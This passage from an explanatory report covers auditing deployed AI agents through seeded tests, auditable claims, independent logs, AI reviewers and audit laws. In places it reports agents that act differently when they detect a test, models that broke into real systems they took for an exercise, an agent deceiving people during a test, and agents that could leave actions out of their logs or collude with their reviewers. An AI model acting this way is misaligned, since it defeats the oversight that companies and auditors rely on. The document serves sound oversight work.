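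The effect could be large. Suppose the purchasing agent recognized 400 of the developer's 500 requests as tests and refused all of them. Its ten failures would then all be among the other 100 requests, a failure rate of 10 percent, compared with 2 percent across all 500. The developer could check this by comparing the two groups, but only if it could tell which requests the agent had recognized.

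Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Anthropic's models made a similar assumption when they attacked real systems that they took to be part of an exercise. That case offers little reassurance, because the mistake led to real break-ins.

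A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave differently because of it. According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, the recognition and the change in behavior can vary partly independently. A high level of awareness of being tested is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't prove that the agent would do worse in real work.

### Making tests more like real work

Testers have tried to reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Lee and colleagues' simulated offices, with 471 documents and more than 8,000 chat messages, revealed the difference between rules in documents and rules from the user, which a test that only stated the rule in the prompt would have missed. Okamoto and colleagues placed their agent in an ordinary workplace chat, which they say suppresses behaviour that depends on recognizing a test. That is plausible, but an agent may still notice that a choice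 involving a cheap, fast but unlawful supplier looks contrived.

Another approach is to build tests from real use. The company could replay last quarter's invoices to the agent in a copy of its payment system. Real invoices don't look staged, and they have the same mix of easy and difficult cases that the agent will face. But real work contains few opportunities to break the law, so testers need a great many cases. If OpenAI's 54,218 tasks do represent ordinary use, they show that a test this large can distinguish between models. The difference between 34 and 73 flags is unlikely to be due to chance if the flags were independent, whereas a test of 500 tasks would probably have found at most one flag for each model.

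Testers can also compare what an agent does in tests with what it does in use. Suppose the purchasing agent holds 30 percent of vaguely worded consultancy invoices in a test, but only 12 percent of similar ones in its daily work. The agent may be treating the tests differently, or the test invoices may be more obviously suspicious. The company shouldn't rely on the test result until it knows which explanation is right.

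Beam's developer made a comparison of this kind and found that one of its evaluations stood out as artificial, which is useful for fixing it. But the developer compared how often the model mentioned tests, not how often it broke the law.

### Seeded tests in live operation

A company can avoid much of the difference between tests and real use by testing the agent while it works. In a seeded test, the auditor places a harmless, fake request to do something unlawful among the agent's normal tasks. For example, the auditor might invent a licensing consultant and send an $8,700 invoice in the consultant's name, with a description suggesting that part of the fee is for an official. If the agent pays, the money goes to an account the company controls.

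A staged test is the closest counterpart to re-performance. The auditor decides the right answer in advance, sees whether the live system reaches it, and doesn't have to rely on anyone's account of what happened. Real bribes are rare, but the auditor can create as many opportunities for bribery as the test needs.

Seeded tests can show which layer stopped a payment. Suppose the auditor sends 60 fake invoices over the quarter. The agent refuses 45 and passes 15 to the lawyer, who refuses 12 and approves three. The agent missed 25 percent of the invoices, the lawyer missed 20 percent of the 15 she received, and together they let through 5 percent. With only 60 invoices in the test, the true share of similar invoices that would get past both could be as high as about 12 percent. A test of the model alone would have measured only the agent's miss rate.

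An agent's suspicion that it is in a test may even help, but only if it can't tell the fake invoices from the real ones. Suppose 40 real invoices in the quarter also call for a refusal. An agent that sees a suspicious invoice would then be right to think it is probably fake. An AI henchman that refuses whenever it suspects a test would therefore refuse the 40 real ones too.

The auditor also has to invent the violations, and people who pay bribes may be better at inventing them than he is. A test with sixty crude invoices can show only that the safeguards stop crude bribes. He can base some of the invoices on past cases, but this won't help with schemes that nobody has discovered.

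A fake request mainly tests whether the agent refuses an unlawful request from someone else, not whether it would think of bribery on its own to get a shipment released. To test that, the auditor would have to create an obstacle, such as a fictitious shipment stuck at customs, and make sure that nothing the agent does about it can reach a real official. AISI's July incident shows why that precaution matters, since the agent tried to deceive people who had no idea they were involved in a test.

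Seeded tests also have drawbacks for the company. The lawyer spends time on files that don't matter, and may resent it if she learns that some of them were meant to catch her out. Someone has to remove the fictitious supplier from the accounts afterwards. The auditor should tell as few people as possible when the tests will take place, for the same reason that financial auditors keep their tests unpredictable. But he must keep his own list of the fake invoices, because a later reviewer of the agent's log may otherwise report them as three real bribes.

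## Evidence from the records of a deployed agent

Seeded tests show how the safeguards handle requests that an auditor invented. To find out what happened to the 40,000 payments the purchasing agent made last quarter, the auditor needs deployment records, meaning logs and other traces of what the agent did in use. Even if a company has millions of log entries, they may not include the information he needs.

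### Turning a statement into an auditable claim

Companies usually describe their safeguards in short statements such as "a person approves every external email". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable only if the company specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
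- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for deciding

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The idea that a claim should specify them comes from assurance work, where auditors accept a job only after checking that a suitable standard exists and that they can get the evidence.

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish that any action violated the policy. It is "supported" if each action met the policy and there is evidence that the records captured every action. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

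This is stricter than the auditor's usual standard, which tolerates some deviations. If the lawyer approved 599 of 600 payments in time, the claim that she approved every one fails, just as it would if she had approved only 300. The method leaves out sampling and materiality, so an auditor who uses it should also report how many exceptions he found. The company could instead make a weaker claim, such as that she approved at least 99 percent in time.

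A company that could choose its claim after seeing the evidence could fit the claim to that evidence. For example, if the approvals for June 12 are missing, a claim about "April to June, except June 12" may be easy to support, but someone could have paid a bribe that day.

### One month of emails

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm says a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant, a permission naming the recipient and the exact attachment, before the email is sent.

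The records come from three systems. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records the deliveries.

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and has an approval step switched on. The auditor cannot tell from this whether the claim about March is true, because the configuration would look the same if the agent had sent no emails or if the approval step had crashed on March 2.

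With all three records, he can check individual emails. One email met the policy because the server recorded a person's approval three seconds before the agent sent it, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient.

On March 6, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after a user apparently clicked to confirm in the agent's chat interface. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log has no grant for it. If that log is complete for the relevant period, this one email contradicts the claim.

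The click doesn't count as an authorization under P-7, which requires a grant from the server. The agent's own software recorded the click, so a faulty or hijacked agent could have logged one that nobody made. Even a real click would show only that someone using that account pressed a button.

The user may still have meant to approve the email. If so, the firm's original statement that a person approves every external email was true of this one in the ordinary sense, even though the auditable claim is false. The auditable claim also leaves out emails without attachments. Anyone relying on the verdict should therefore read the auditable claim as well as the firm's original statement.

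The agent's log lists no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. This email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake because the grant may have existed.

Finally, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's validly signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which without a record of who sent it.

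### Coverage and exact approval

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for supporting a claim like this one. The first is coverage, which normally requires a record of every action, written by neither the agent nor its operators.

Suppose the purchasing agent's log lists 600 payments to intermediaries, all approved. The agent may have made only those payments, or it may have made a 601st without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log can never justify the verdict "supported" for the claim that every payment was approved. Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence. If the approval log is complete, one payment in the bank's records with no matching approval is enough.

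This argument assumes that the agent may omit actions from its log but never invents any. That assumption is reasonable for violations, because an agent has little reason to log a bribe it didn't pay, but less reasonable for checks, because it could log a sanctions check it never made.

The second condition is that the approval must cover the exact action. If the lawyer approved $800 and the agent paid $8,000, the difference won't show in a log entry that reads only "approved". The approval should specify the payee's account, the amount and the invoice. It can cover several payments if it lists them. Zhao and colleagues think one approval for a list of payments may be better than a separate click for each, because people who have to click constantly may stop reading.

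### Complete records and tamper-proof records

The third condition is that the auditor must check completeness separately from tampering. Companies often protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain, unless they can also rewrite every entry after it. But the chain stays intact if an action was never logged.

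In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the logs written by an agent's harness. In 14 runs they made the harness omit the model's reply from its log, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the harness's hash-chain check.

They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool request at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a new one, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had gaps of this kind or a similar one. Of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined, none keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. (AI models did the examining, and a model from a second vendor reached the same overall conclusion.)

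Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs. The AI reader that was best at telling the altered logs from the originals flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the originals. Another AI reader flagged 85 percent of the altered logs, but also 42 percent of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the originals.

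Comparing the log with a separate ledger worked much better. The ledger recorded the messages between harness and model and the programs the agent ran. On a new set of runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The runs were short coding tasks, so these figures may not carry over to payments.

The source of the second record also matters. In a harder test, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed, and wrote the same false result in its log. The ledger of messages then contained the false result too. The researchers caught it in all 11 runs where it occurred, because the ledger also recorded how the test program had ended. For the purchasing agent, this is a reason to prefer the bank's record of payments to the payment software's messages about them.

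Even an authentic, unaltered record may cover less than a reader thinks. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that fingerprints web pages and reads at most 8,388,608 bytes of each. It read exactly that many bytes at 74 addresses, so those fingerprints were correct but may have covered only part of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why.

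### Checking the lawyer's approvals against the bank

The company with the purchasing agent claims that a lawyer approves every payment to an intermediary. To make this claim auditable, the company could say that before the bank sent each transfer to an intermediary between April 1 and June 30, a lawyer approved the payee's account, the amount and the invoice, as version 2 of the approval rule requires.

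The auditor gets the list of transfers directly from the bank. The payment software writes the approval log, which the agent can't change, and the purchasing department maintains the list of intermediaries. He compares these three records with the agent's log and might find cases like the following.

| Bank's record | Approval log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| $4,200 to a customs broker on April 9 | The lawyer approved the same account, amount and invoice on April 8 | The payment met the rule |
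| $9,500 to a licensing consultant on May 6 | No approval in a complete log, though the agent's log has the note "legal confirmed in chat" | The payment violated the rule and contradicts the claim |
| $8,000 to a broker on May 20 | The lawyer approved $800 on May 19 | The payment violated the rule, because the approval doesn't cover it |
| $3,100 to a broker on June 12 | The log covering the days before the payment is missing | Undecidable |
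| $2,700 to a broker on June 20, missing from the agent's log | The lawyer approved the same account, amount and invoice on June 19 | The payment met the rule, but the agent's log is incomplete |

He should check the bank's list against the agent's log to find payments the agent didn't log. He should also check the log against the bank's list for payments the bank never made, which may mean that a supplier is still waiting for its money or that the agent paid it some other way.

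The bank doesn't know which payees are intermediaries, and the supplier list may misclassify some of them. So the auditor has to test the list itself, for example by comparing all the payees with the brokers named in the company's customs filings. He also needs a breakdown of any transfer that combines several invoices.

Finally, the bank's records cover only the accounts at that bank. If the agent can use a company credit card, he also needs the card statements, or evidence that the card didn't work for such payments.

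### Who can check 40,000 payments

Ordinary software can do most of this matching, but at five minutes per payment, reading the invoices and contracts for 40,000 payments would take more than 3,300 hours. That is about seven people working full time for the quarter, so a company will be tempted to give the reading to another AI model.

A review of an agent's records should first use software to check everything that an exact rule can decide. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), AI models that looked for violations directly in agents' logs often misjudged both violations and compliant behavior. Results were better, even with small models, when the model only labeled individual events and a formal rule then decided whether their sequence was allowed. This approach suits rules like "no payment before approval." An AI reviewer is more useful for questions like whether a "liaison fee" looks like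 a bribe.

### Reviewers that share a model with the agent

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the purchasing agent may miss the same faults. To model how much this matters, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the agent and the reviewer each miss 10 percent of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent then misses 100, which the reviewer has to find.

They also assume that, when both use the same model family, 90 percent of these misses have a common cause, such as a hidden instruction that deceives every model in the family. The reviewer then catches only about 10 of the 100. If the company's internal audit team reports 60 percent of those, about 6 of the 100 are reported (5.9 percent before rounding). If the misses were fully independent, the same reporting rate would give 54 percent.

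Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the 5.9 percent entirely from values they chose, so it is not a measurement. When they vary the share of common misses from 80 to 95 percent and the reporting rate from 40 to 80 percent, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find by themselves.

The result is zero for two of the model's four kinds of fault, whatever the values of those two shares. These faults are an operator rewriting the log afterwards and the agent secretly coordinating with the reviewer. Under the model's assumptions, nobody can detect either fault without tamper-evident records, so a better reviewer makes no difference until the company has such records.

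A reviewer model from another vendor should help, but probably less than one would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a common share of 46 percent for such a reviewer, which means it catches about half of what the agent missed. They derived this share from an experiment, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. The judges weren't being used to audit agents, so the 46 percent figure is only a rough guide.

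Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. With an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors, the design effect used for clustered payments gives the same result, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5.

According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models' errors are more alike if the models have the same developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate. A company that buys the best model from each of two vendors may therefore get less independence than it expects. A human reviewer doesn't share the agent's software, but a convincing false contract can deceive them both.

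### How much AI reviewers catch

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores AI monitors by their miss rate, the share of misbehavior they fail to flag, and their false alarm rate, the share of harmless behavior they flag. Both rates are necessary because a monitor could achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging everything.

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review recordings of agents doing office tasks. When the model checked every action, it caught 81.5 percent of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of the safe ones. When rules first picked out the risky actions, the model caught 72.8 percent and wrongly flagged 5.9 percent.

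The second version used 14,600 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per run instead of 47,800. If a quarter's 40,000 payments were of similar length, it would use about 580 million tokens instead of 1.9 billion.

The detection rates may be too high. The researchers kept only runs that two earlier checks had both labeled harmful or both labeled safe, which probably removed many of the hard cases. They also counted a detection whenever the model's provider refused to process the recording. Refusals account for 14 of the 59 harmful runs the cheaper version caught, and without them its detection rate could be as low as 55.6 percent. A refusal alerts the company that something may be wrong, but a person then has to find out what.

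*PROBE* (2026) describes a much less discriminating reviewer, which flagged 77 percent of 207 cases as violations of the agents' rules. People found violations in only 20 percent. The reviewer caught 38 of those 42 violations and raised 121 false alarms.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports tests, on generated conversations, of an automatic quality check for a food-ordering agent in real use. In one batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, but the check did not mark any of the conversations as failing. In an earlier batch, it had caught two of nine recurring problems.

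The AI judge behind this check had detected many defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted possible bugs in 125. Most concerned the customer's order or its confirmation step, but the scoring form had no category for these, so the judge nearly always filed them under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use the judge's scores. An auditor should therefore trace a few flagged problems to see whether they reach someone who can act on them.

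### Correcting a flag rate for reviewer error

Suppose an AI reviewer flags 1 percent of the purchasing agent's 40,000 payments. The true violation rate could be higher or lower, because the reviewer misses some violations and flags some lawful payments. The auditor can correct for these errors if he knows how often the reviewer makes each kind.

The flags consist of violations that the reviewer caught and lawful payments that it flagged by mistake:

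flag rate = share caught × violation rate + false alarm rate × (1 − violation rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the violation rate:

violation rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (share caught − false alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and epidemiologists have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of violations and flags 0.5 percent of lawful payments, the estimate is

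(0.01 − 0.005) / (0.80 − 0.005) ≈ 0.0063, or 0.63 percent.

That is about 250 violations among the 40,000 payments. The reviewer caught about 200 of them and missed about 50. It flagged 400 payments in all, so about half its flags were false.

The auditor has to measure the reviewer's error rates on cases whose right answers are known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a set of cases and reporting a confidence interval, which can be very wide. Suppose the auditor estimated the false alarm rate of 0.5 percent from five false alarms in 1,000 lawful payments. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 percent. The number of violations could then be from zero to about 420, even if he knows exactly what share of violations the reviewer catches. With 50 false alarms in 10,000 lawful payments, the range narrows to about 170 to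 320.

The correction is especially unstable if the reviewer flags lawful payments almost as often as violations. The formula necessarily gives the correct 20 percent with the error rates measured in *PROBE*, because those rates come from the same cases. But if the false alarm rate were 70 percent instead of 73, the estimate would rise to 33 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one.

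The formula also gives a negative number of violations if the flag rate is below the false alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) then sets the estimate to zero. For the purchasing agent, zero would be misleading. If the reviewer normally flags 0.5 percent of lawful payments, it should produce about 200 false alarms a quarter. If it produces none, the company should check whether someone has disconnected it.

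It would often be better for a person to read all 400 flagged files. If the person confirms 200 violations, the auditor no longer needs the false alarm rate and can divide 200 by 0.80, the assumed share of violations the reviewer catches, to estimate a total of 250. But the estimate still depends on that share. If the reviewer really catches only 40 percent, there were 500 violations and it missed 300.

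A random sample of the unflagged payments won't easily reveal missed violations, because even 300 would be fewer than one in 100 of those payments. Seeding known violations and measuring the share the reviewer catches works better. The auditor should measure that share separately for each kind of violation, because a reviewer that catches 95 percent of payments to sanctioned parties may catch only 30 percent of bribes.

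### What the records cannot show

Some legal questions remain open even if every record is complete and accurate. Suppose a company may pay a consultant only a "reasonable" fee, and its records show that it paid $9,000 for two days' work. Two competent lawyers might still disagree about whether that was reasonable. The company could replace the term with a limit of $3,000 a day, which a computer can check, but a consultant could then charge $2,900 a day for work worth $500 and still comply.

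The verdicts in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* are about whether actions followed a stated policy, not whether they were legal. If the lawyer approved a bribe before the bank sent the money, the payment followed the approval rule but was still a crime.

Records also can't show what the lawyer understood when she approved a payment. The payment software can store exactly what was on her screen, which is worth doing because she couldn't have considered a fact that was missing from it. But she may have overlooked something the screen did show, or noticed it without realizing that it mattered.

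Some violations may also be missing from all of the records. An independent record covers only actions that pass through the system that writes it. If the agent emails a permit officer to offer the officer's brother a summer job, no money leaves the bank, so the bank's records will still match the approval log. The auditor could find the offer in the mail gateway's records if he checks them. If the sales director makes the offer by telephone, there may be no record of it.

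## What existing AI audit rules and proposals require to be tested

Most rules and proposals for auditing AI concern the companies that develop the most capable models, often called frontier models. The audits check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. Large developers usually publish these procedures in a safety framework, a document that describes how the company will recognize and limit the most severe risks from its models.

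| Scheme | Status | What it tests | Date or period | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; yearly audits from 2028 | Implementation and operation of the developer's framework, and a little of its design | Every year, with no period specified | Everything reasonably necessary, though the developer may restrict copying |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register from 2029 | Controls that the client chooses | The client chooses | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps |
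| California SB 813 | Law; voluntary for companies | Risks that an AI system poses | Still to be settled | By agreement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Mostly design, which the provider usually checks itself | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Authorities can ask for logs |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Law; enforced since July 2023 | A hiring tool's results for different groups | No more than a year before use | Data on past applicants, or test data |
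| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls | Up to the companies | Up to the companies |
| Reviews of compliance with a safety framework | Some developers have promised them | Implementation, and sometimes operation | Once, or every year | From organization charts to technical systems |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposal | Safety claims, systems and practices | Until a key assumption fails | Deeper at higher levels |
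| Required law-following design | Proposal | An agent's design | Depends on the law adopted | Depends on the law adopted |

### Illinois and the yearly audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois modeled much of the law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither requires audits. Such laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Outsiders then largely have to rely on the developer's own account.

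The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework, implement it, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has done so.

The audit tests design only lightly. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, but the Act doesn't say how strict those thresholds must be. A developer could set them so high that no model reaches them, follow its framework, and pass. The auditor must also give a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. An auditor could use that assessment to criticize the controls' design, but could also just describe the developer's organizational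 structure.

The Act is stronger on operation. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. But the Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", and it doesn't specify what period an audit covers or how many records the auditor should examine. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor also start on the same day. An auditor working in January 2028 will therefore have almost nothing to test except design and implementation, like the auditor of a new service provider who can only write a Type 1 report.

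The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, and the Act includes none of the changes that made the auditors there more accurate.

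A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Publicity may matter more than the penalty, since the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

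### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two related laws on September 9, 2026. Neither requires any company to have an audit.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. The definition covers the controls around the AI system more clearly than the system's own conduct. It may not cover an audit of the purchasing agent's sanctions screen, because sanctions law is federal.

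The report must say whether the client has "implemented and adhered to" the safety standards and protocols within the audit's scope. This wording is close to the auditor's distinction between implementation and operation. The report must also list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. For example, an auditor who saw the purchasing agent's log but never got the bank's records would have to disclose that gap.

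Registered auditors may not audit controls they designed. They may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client on the same subject in the past 12 months. They must follow widely recognized standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their profession's existing rules.

SB 813 creates a category of assessors called independent verification organizations. Participation is voluntary for companies, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency must begin work on selecting and regulating these organizations by January 1, 2028, with help from working groups on standards. CIO Dive describes their job as assessing whether AI systems comply with state law, whereas the official summary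 in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) refers to the risks a system poses. These descriptions could lead to very different audits, because an agent that regularly pays small bribes poses little risk of catastrophe but repeatedly breaks the law.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious. Under one, a developer whose model was certified when it injured someone would have been presumed in court to have taken reasonable care. That would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier, the kind of incentive Krawiec blamed for cosmetic compliance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described another version with an "advanced safety standard" for systems that achieve "demonstrable outcomes". The official summary of the final law mentions neither the presumption nor the standard.

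### The EU's logs and New York City's bias audits

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the AI system as well as the company, but the main ones apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so these requirements probably would not apply to the purchasing agent. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

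A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. Its provider must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the organization using it must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary competence and authority. The provider also needs a quality-management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, product changes and monitoring after sale.

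These duties create much of the evidence that an auditor testing operating effectiveness would want, but in most cases nobody outside the company has to examine it. The provider of a typical hiring system checks the system's compliance itself before selling it. An outside body is involved in checking some systems, mainly certain biometric ones and regulated products, and may return to check that the provider still applies its quality-management system. The Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. If an agent broke the law in March and the company discovered this in October, it could already have deleted the relevant logs without breaching that minimum.

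New York City's Local Law 144 looks at results. An employer may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 40 and 30 percent, and the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still meet the audit requirement, though it may be violating antidiscrimination law. The ratio also doesn't measure outcome effectiveness, because it doesn't show how many women would have advanced without the tool. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on data from other employers, whose applicants may be quite different.

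*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others could have concluded that their tools weren't covered, because the law applies only to tools that strongly influence the decision. There was no complete list of covered tools to check against.

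The city's enforcement had problems too. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors re-performed the review on the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of the 17 may not be real violations, but a difference that large suggests that the department's control was barely operating.

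### Voluntary promises and compliance reviews

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor could do anything from reading a policy to examining a year's records. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal law or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if it requires substantially equivalent audits, so the accord probably wouldn't qualify.

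Some developers had already promised outside reviews of their safety frameworks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the company follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk.

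Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model for hacking ability before release, and the company gives each model one easy test. The company would pass a compliance review but should fail an adequacy review. An adequacy review is close to a test of design effectiveness, while a compliance review covers implementation and, if the reviewer examines enough records, operating effectiveness.

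The evidence used in third-party compliance reviews can vary widely. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm compares documents such as organization charts with the framework as written, which hardly tests whether the controls operate. A company that did only this could still truthfully announce that it had passed a third-party compliance review. In the most thorough version, the reviewer also uses internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems, and repeats the review every 12 months. The reviewer first translates the framework into specific controls. For example, "We protect our models from theft" might become "two named people approve every transfer of model files", which the reviewer can check against a list of transfers.

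Compliance reviews also depend on how much the framework promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Seven frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores aren't only due to impossible standards. The scores measure what companies wrote, though, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

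Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. A reviewer can never find that a company broke such a promise, because the company only has to consider the step if it sees fit. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, which would check whether the company had followed its procedures but not whether the results were good. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If the company continued development without adequate safeguards, a compliance reviewer might have to record a breach under the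 old policy but not under the new one.

OpenAI committed in 2025 to outside audits of its security controls, as Homewood and colleagues note. These audits concern how well the company protects its models and data more than what its agents do. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to ANI. Evaluators who stay for months could see safeguards operating, which the METR and Redwood reviewers could hardly do in six days at OpenAI. How useful their work is will depend on which records they can open and whether they may publish what they find.

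### Assurance levels and findings that lapse

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organization, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company.

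Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon, and they think the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Some contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from more demand for audits, though saying that half the levels are not yet feasible does little to promote audits.

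An audit's level describes its evidence, not its result. A bad result in a second-level audit is more trustworthy than a good result in a first-level one. A high level also doesn't by itself show that the auditor examined whether safeguards work in practice.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. A finding about the purchasing agent might assume a particular model version, version 2 of the approval rule, and invoices in English. If the developer updated the model on May 20, the finding would lapse that day. The Illinois audit has no such condition, so a developer could release a very different model a week after the audit, and the report would remain its latest until the following year's audit.

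If findings lapse too easily, however, a company may rarely have a valid one. For example, if a developer replaced its model every two months and each audit took a month, the company would have no current finding half the time. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of everything that changes quickly. For the purchasing agent, a model update would void a finding that the agent recognizes bribes, but a finding that the bank's list of payments is complete could remain valid. Without the monitoring, customers might not know that a vendor's unannounced update had made a finding lapse.

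### Requiring law-following design

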